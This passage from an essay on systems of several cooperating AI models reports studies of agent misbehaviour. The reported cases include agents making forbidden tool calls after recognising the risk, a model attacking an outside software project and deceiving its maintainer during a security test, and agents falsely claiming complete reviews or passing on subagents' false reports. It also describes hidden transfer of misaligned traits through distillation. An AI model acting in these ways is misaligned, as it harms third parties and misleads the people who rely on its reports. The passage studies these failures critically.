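Claude's lead came mostly from caution about using tools. With neutral instructions, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool at all in 74% of runs. In runs where they used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. When Claude failed, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the risk first. In one case it identified the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it, resolved not to help bypass security, and then tried to read four sets of live credentials. It reasoned that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary.

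Cartagena and Teixeira also cite earlier work with similar results. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the prompts, although it had refused the same requests in chat. In *ODCV-Bench* (2025), a test of agents under pressure to meet performance targets, models identified their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases.

### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

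In those tests the user asked for something harmful, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a case in which nobody had. In a July 2026 security test, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it tried to attack an outside software project and deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

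Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation without internet access. When the record of a long task outgrows what a model can read, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model resume its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. The weights and the information were the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from whether the model was resuming the task or answering a question.

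With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The instruction therefore affected its actions far more than its own judgement of the harm did.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between answer and action depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would do harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

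One explanation is that a direct question makes a model think about something it would otherwise ignore. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. In other runs, Mythos 5 considered the matter but concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue.

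They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and related incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If training for task completion did encourage motivated reasoning, safety training in conversation was competing with a reward that applied mainly to action.

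The institute then ran eight models through 100 varied challenges, all simulated, to find out how common the behaviour was:

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to complete an attack on an outside party (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

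Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5. Better training may be the reason, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The institute couldn't separate the two explanations. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. GPT-5.5's 0% rate is also weak evidence of restraint, since it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping.

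These results come from cybersecurity challenges with safeguards switched off, and they may not hold for office work or booking holidays. But they show that using one model for both conversation and action doesn't guarantee that its judgement in one will control its behaviour in the other. A general model therefore needs safety tests in both modes, just as separate conversational and tool-using models would.

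### Separate tests for the chat and work versions

OpenAI already tests models differently for conversation and for action. When it released the chat-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it published a separate system card, a report on the model's safety tests. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover disallowed content, users under 18, long conversations about mental health, attempts to talk the model out of refusing, and factual errors. The contents list has no section on misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks. The July card, for the version that Work and Codex kept using, reports separate evaluations of such behaviour in programming, which found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

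OpenAI's tests of the August version went beyond conversation. One tested whether malicious instructions hidden in text from connected apps could mislead the model, which scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI also repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities and assigned the same risk levels as in July.

Safety can vary even within conversation. The August version of Sol scored 0.808 on difficult cases involving teenagers and eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the chat model it replaced. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, it scored 0.901, down from 0.967, though OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. The company ran these tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use it, so the results are weak evidence of how the model behaves at higher settings. As in its accuracy tests, OpenAI compared Sol only with earlier chat models, so the results don't show whether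 the tuning made it safer or less safe than the version in Work.

### What models inherit from a shared base

Types that share a base model can pass traits to one another in ways that unrelated models can't. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%.

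In a more worrying version, the researchers first trained the teacher to write insecure code. This kind of training also makes a model's ordinary conversation malicious, so the behaviour spreads from one setting to another. The researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

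The reason lies in how training changes weights. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let *J* list how much each weight affects some output, such as the next number in a list. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J* · Δ, where the dot again means multiplying weight by weight and adding. Training the student to match that output moves its weights in the direction (*J* · Δ) *J*. Multiplying this move by the teacher's change gives

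Δ · (*J* · Δ) *J* = (*J* · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was (0.2, 0.1) and *J* is (1, −1), the outputs differ by 0.1. The student moves in the direction (0.1, −0.1), and its product with the teacher's change is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which is the square of 0.1. This holds whatever the text is about. But if the two models have different bases, the same output depends on their weights in different ways, so the student's *J* no longer matches the teacher's and the product can be negative.

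The experiments fit this account. The trait did not pass between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model, but traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to have had the same starting point. The proof covers only small steps and doesn't establish how strong a trait will be after full training.

This makes distillation riskier for a developer who builds several types from one base. A tool-using model that has learned to cut corners could pass the habit to a conversational model through worked solutions that contain nothing objectionable, and filtering the text wouldn't remove it. Merging specialists into one model carries the same risk if they share its base. Good traits could spread this way too, but the experiments mostly checked student models' answers to questions, so they are no evidence that a safe disposition would carry over to a model's actions.

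Using different base models closes this hidden channel, although a student can still copy bad behaviour that is visible in its training examples. Developers also have to repeat the safety training for each base, but the models may be less likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose a conversational model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a tool-using model refuses 70%. If a request has to get past both and their failures are independent, 1.5% of harmful requests succeed. If the tool-using model accepts everything that gets past the conversational one, 5% do. Types with a shared base are probably closer to the second case.

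A system can therefore be safer than its weakest model if every request has to pass the stronger one first. If a router sends harmful requests straight to the tool-using model, 30% get through. When the danger arises during the task, only the model doing the work can stop it. A conversational model that refused every harmful request would still have forwarded the request that led to the UK institute's incident, because that request was legitimate.

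## What changes for people when several models share the work

In a system of several models, the user usually deals with only one. The others may search, spend money or make mistakes without the user knowing they exist. This design choice affects what the user can find out and correct, and whom they can hold responsible.

### One request, from the user to the booking and back

Suppose the Lisbon traveller, who has the same budget and still dislikes early flights, asks a conversational model to book the trip. At this point the traveller knows everything that matters, and if the model gets the request wrong, the traveller can correct it with another sentence.

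The conversational model then writes a brief for a tool-using model. The traveller may never see this brief, and so may be unable to correct it if it leaves out the remark about flights. The company that designed the handoff would be at fault for that omission, because the traveller's instruction was clear.

While the tool-using model works, the interface can list its searches and let the traveller stop the task. The last good time to correct a mistake is just before payment, because afterwards a correction depends on the airline's refund rules. An approval screen with flight times and a total price would show a 6 a.m. departure, but one with only a button to book the trip probably wouldn't.

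The results then go back to the conversational model, which writes the reply. The traveller can question this model, but it didn't do the search and may have only a summary to answer from.

No simple legal rule assigns responsibility along such a chain, but a case about a single chatbot offers some guidance. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't blame a background model for what its conversational model tells a customer. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot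 that belonged to the seller. If a traveller's own agent books the wrong flight, the traveller may still owe the airline the fare and would have to recover it from the agent's provider, whose terms may limit what it pays.

When the models come from different companies, the customer may not be able to tell whose model failed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this. It counts software as a product and holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so an injured person can claim full compensation from either. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted plane ticket.

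### The reporting problem

The reply that the traveller reads is one model's account of another model's work. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports by agents, defines the basic failure by comparing two yes-or-no judgements. Let *e* be 1 if the record of the task shows that the agent completed it, and 0 if not. Let *r* be 1 if the final report indicates that the agent completed it, and 0 if not. The report is unfaithful when

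*r* > *e*

which happens only when *r* is 1 and *e* is 0. The definition describes a mismatch and doesn't treat it as evidence of an intention to deceive. An agent that can't open an airline's website and estimates the fare is still faithful if its report discloses the estimate.

When a conversational model relays a tool-using model's reports, people receive the results second-hand. Suppose the tool-using model completes 80 of 100 bookings and admits half of its 20 failures. If the conversational model repeats whatever it receives, it tells travellers that 90 bookings succeeded, and 10 of those reports, or 11%, are false. A more honest conversational model would do no better, because it has no other information. If the conversational model also checks for the airline's confirmation and catches 8 of the 10 false reports, it reports 82 successes, of which 2 are false.

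*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents' reports are false. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was short enough for the models to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

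| Model | Covered every file (%) | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap (%) | Incomplete runs: left it out (%) | Incomplete runs: claimed a complete review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 20 | 28 | 53 |

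Gemini's row is based on only 40 runs because it refused three of the five tasks. Across all the models, a user who assumed a review was complete whenever the report didn't mention a gap would have been right at most 37% of the time.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. Runs that reported an incomplete review missed 77%, but the user then knew that someone still had to finish it.

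In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six Claude and GPT models to use subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent starts and gives work to. With subagents, more runs covered every file. But each model still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of its incomplete reviews. That share was higher with subagents than without them for the Claude models, and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. A main agent may not know which files its subagents opened, so it may be repeating some of their false claims.

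Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly cites preliminary measurements suggesting that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, pointed to these measurements when the company had it review a draft of the card's alignment section against internal records. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse settings with subagents in future.

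The rates Smyth and colleagues found probably don't apply to every task. They used only five scenarios and made them demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they did not test this. Training models to admit failure hasn't solved the problem. To correct false claims by o3, OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

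The traveller can catch some false reports much more easily than others. If the agent claims to have booked a flight, the traveller can look for the airline's confirmation email. But if it claims to have compared every fare, there is no such email to check, and the traveller may pay £60 too much without ever finding out.

### How well people judge delegated work

If models' reports are unreliable, people have to notice the errors themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people delegate tasks, and how visible the failures are. They used a language model to classify 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running models at home. They found 6,623 cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. In about one in ten of these, the agent had reported doing something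 it hadn't done.

The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each showing one of 23 kinds of failure, and rate how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included false reports of work, risky actions taken without asking, and passing work to subagents without permission. The last would be especially hard to notice through a conversational model, since the user may not know how many agents are involved.

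People's memories are an unreliable record of these failures. Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific example when asked before reading any scenarios. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 who later read a scenario about it had experienced it. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. This may be because they had learned to cope with it, or because people can only report the failures they noticed.

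The study measured people's expectations but did not test whether they would catch an error in a real report. Its participants used agents often, and almost half were software engineers. After a false report, they tended to start checking the work by hand. One now always reviews a line-by-line record of the agent's changes instead of relying on its summary. Travellers can't easily do this, because they have no such record of a search, and checking every fare again would take as long as planning the trip themselves.

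### When the familiar model disappears

Users notice a change in the model they talk to much more readily than a search that was not run. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

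Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts by only 381 accounts from nine days of the first protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something close to one, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person with a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights, although the data show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to appear together.

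*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, covers both protests. It used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, 42% asked for continued access, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. Wu's checks on the classification are still preliminary, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users.

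OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But only paying customers could select it by then, so if the figure is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who had the choice. OpenAI said that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model once it judged that newer ones had improved enough in personality and creative work.

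Many of the reasons users gave concern conversation, so people would probably mind a change of background model much less. A developer that keeps the conversational and background models separate could improve the reasoning or the searches without changing the model users talk to. Accuracy tests don't measure this advantage of dividing the work.

However, keeping a model because people are attached to it isn't always good for them. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for being too flattering, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the protesters as fans of an overly agreeable model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper treats the protest as grief more than a rational judgement about lost abilities, which seems too simple given Wu's finding that more than a quarter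 of the posts that gave reasons argued that nothing else did the same job.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

A company can also switch models during a conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

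Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models on them. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router worked message by message, and each switch was temporary. Turley described its scope as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

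Paying customers complained that OpenAI had overridden their choice of model without their consent, according to *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025). Others found the practice patronising, The Decoder reported, especially as harmless personal messages seemed to trigger it. The evidence that such messages trigger it is anecdotal and comes mainly from one user's investigation, Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which others repeated with similar results. In Wu's larger collection, 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that covers safety settings and other restrictions as well as routing.

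OpenAI's reasons for switching models are strongest for a person in crisis, who may have picked the model least able to help and may be in no state to pick another. They are weaker for someone who is merely sad or affectionate, because that person can choose for themselves and the switch takes away the style of reply they wanted. Neither case explains why OpenAI didn't display a notice when it switched models.

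OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model reduced responses to distress that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. If the default model handles such conversations well, fewer of them need to be rerouted. The question of consent remains, however, because the company has still changed how the model responds to emotional messages, and users have even more difficulty detecting a change within one model than a switch between two.

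### Who answers, who chooses and who is told

A simple remedy for divided responsibility is to have the user deal with a single front model and make the company behind it answerable for the whole chain. This fits the Air Canada ruling and spares the traveller from working out which component failed. However, to verify the other models' work, the front model would need a full record of what they did or independent evidence such as a booking confirmation. Without these, it could make a false report more convincing by repeating it confidently. It could also hide a pattern of failures in one component from everyone except the company.

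Other people want visible labels and a choice of model. After GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman admitted that a fault in the automatic switcher had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day, and he planned to make it clearer which model was active (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps*, 2025). OpenAI soon added manual modes and let users see which model had written an answer by holding the pointer over the "Regenerate" button (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

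Many people don't want to choose a model, or don't know enough to choose well. Very few free users chose reasoning models before GPT-5's router did it for them. Labels can also confuse people, as they did in September 2026, when GPT-6 came to Work and Codex before Chat. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat*, columnist Graham Barlow said he had never bothered with the switch between Chat and Work, and suspected that most readers hadn't either. That is an anecdote, but it shows that people can see a menu without understanding it. The same label can also refer to different models in different places, as the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

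The EU's AI Act requires companies to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but that rule doesn't require them to name the model that answers or reveal that several models took part.

The remaining option is to let the system choose and tell the user what it has chosen. Anthropic adopted this in June 2026 after trying the opposite. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the company would limit the model's help with some requests about developing advanced AI, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what they asked or tell them that it wouldn't. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic apologised and promised that Fable 5 would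 visibly hand such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic justified the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison, saying that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company needs more time to make it robust. This argument has some force when people are trying to get round a restriction, but almost none when a company switches models to save money or to comfort someone. Even if a company discloses a switch, it still makes the decision without the user's agreement, and the replacement may be worse. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, though it judged the combination safer because the older model is less capable.

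These remedies concern which model acts or answers, but someone who has delegated a task also needs to know what the agent did. Mittal and colleagues propose that an agent preview a consequential task before starting it, group its actions by goal while it works, and finish with evidence such as screenshots or a short replay. For the trip to Lisbon, the preview could show the budget and the rule about early flights so that the traveller could correct them before the agent starts. Afterwards, the evidence could include the fares the agent found and the websites it failed to open. The software would have to take this evidence from the record of the task, because a model asked to write its own list could leave out the same things as before.
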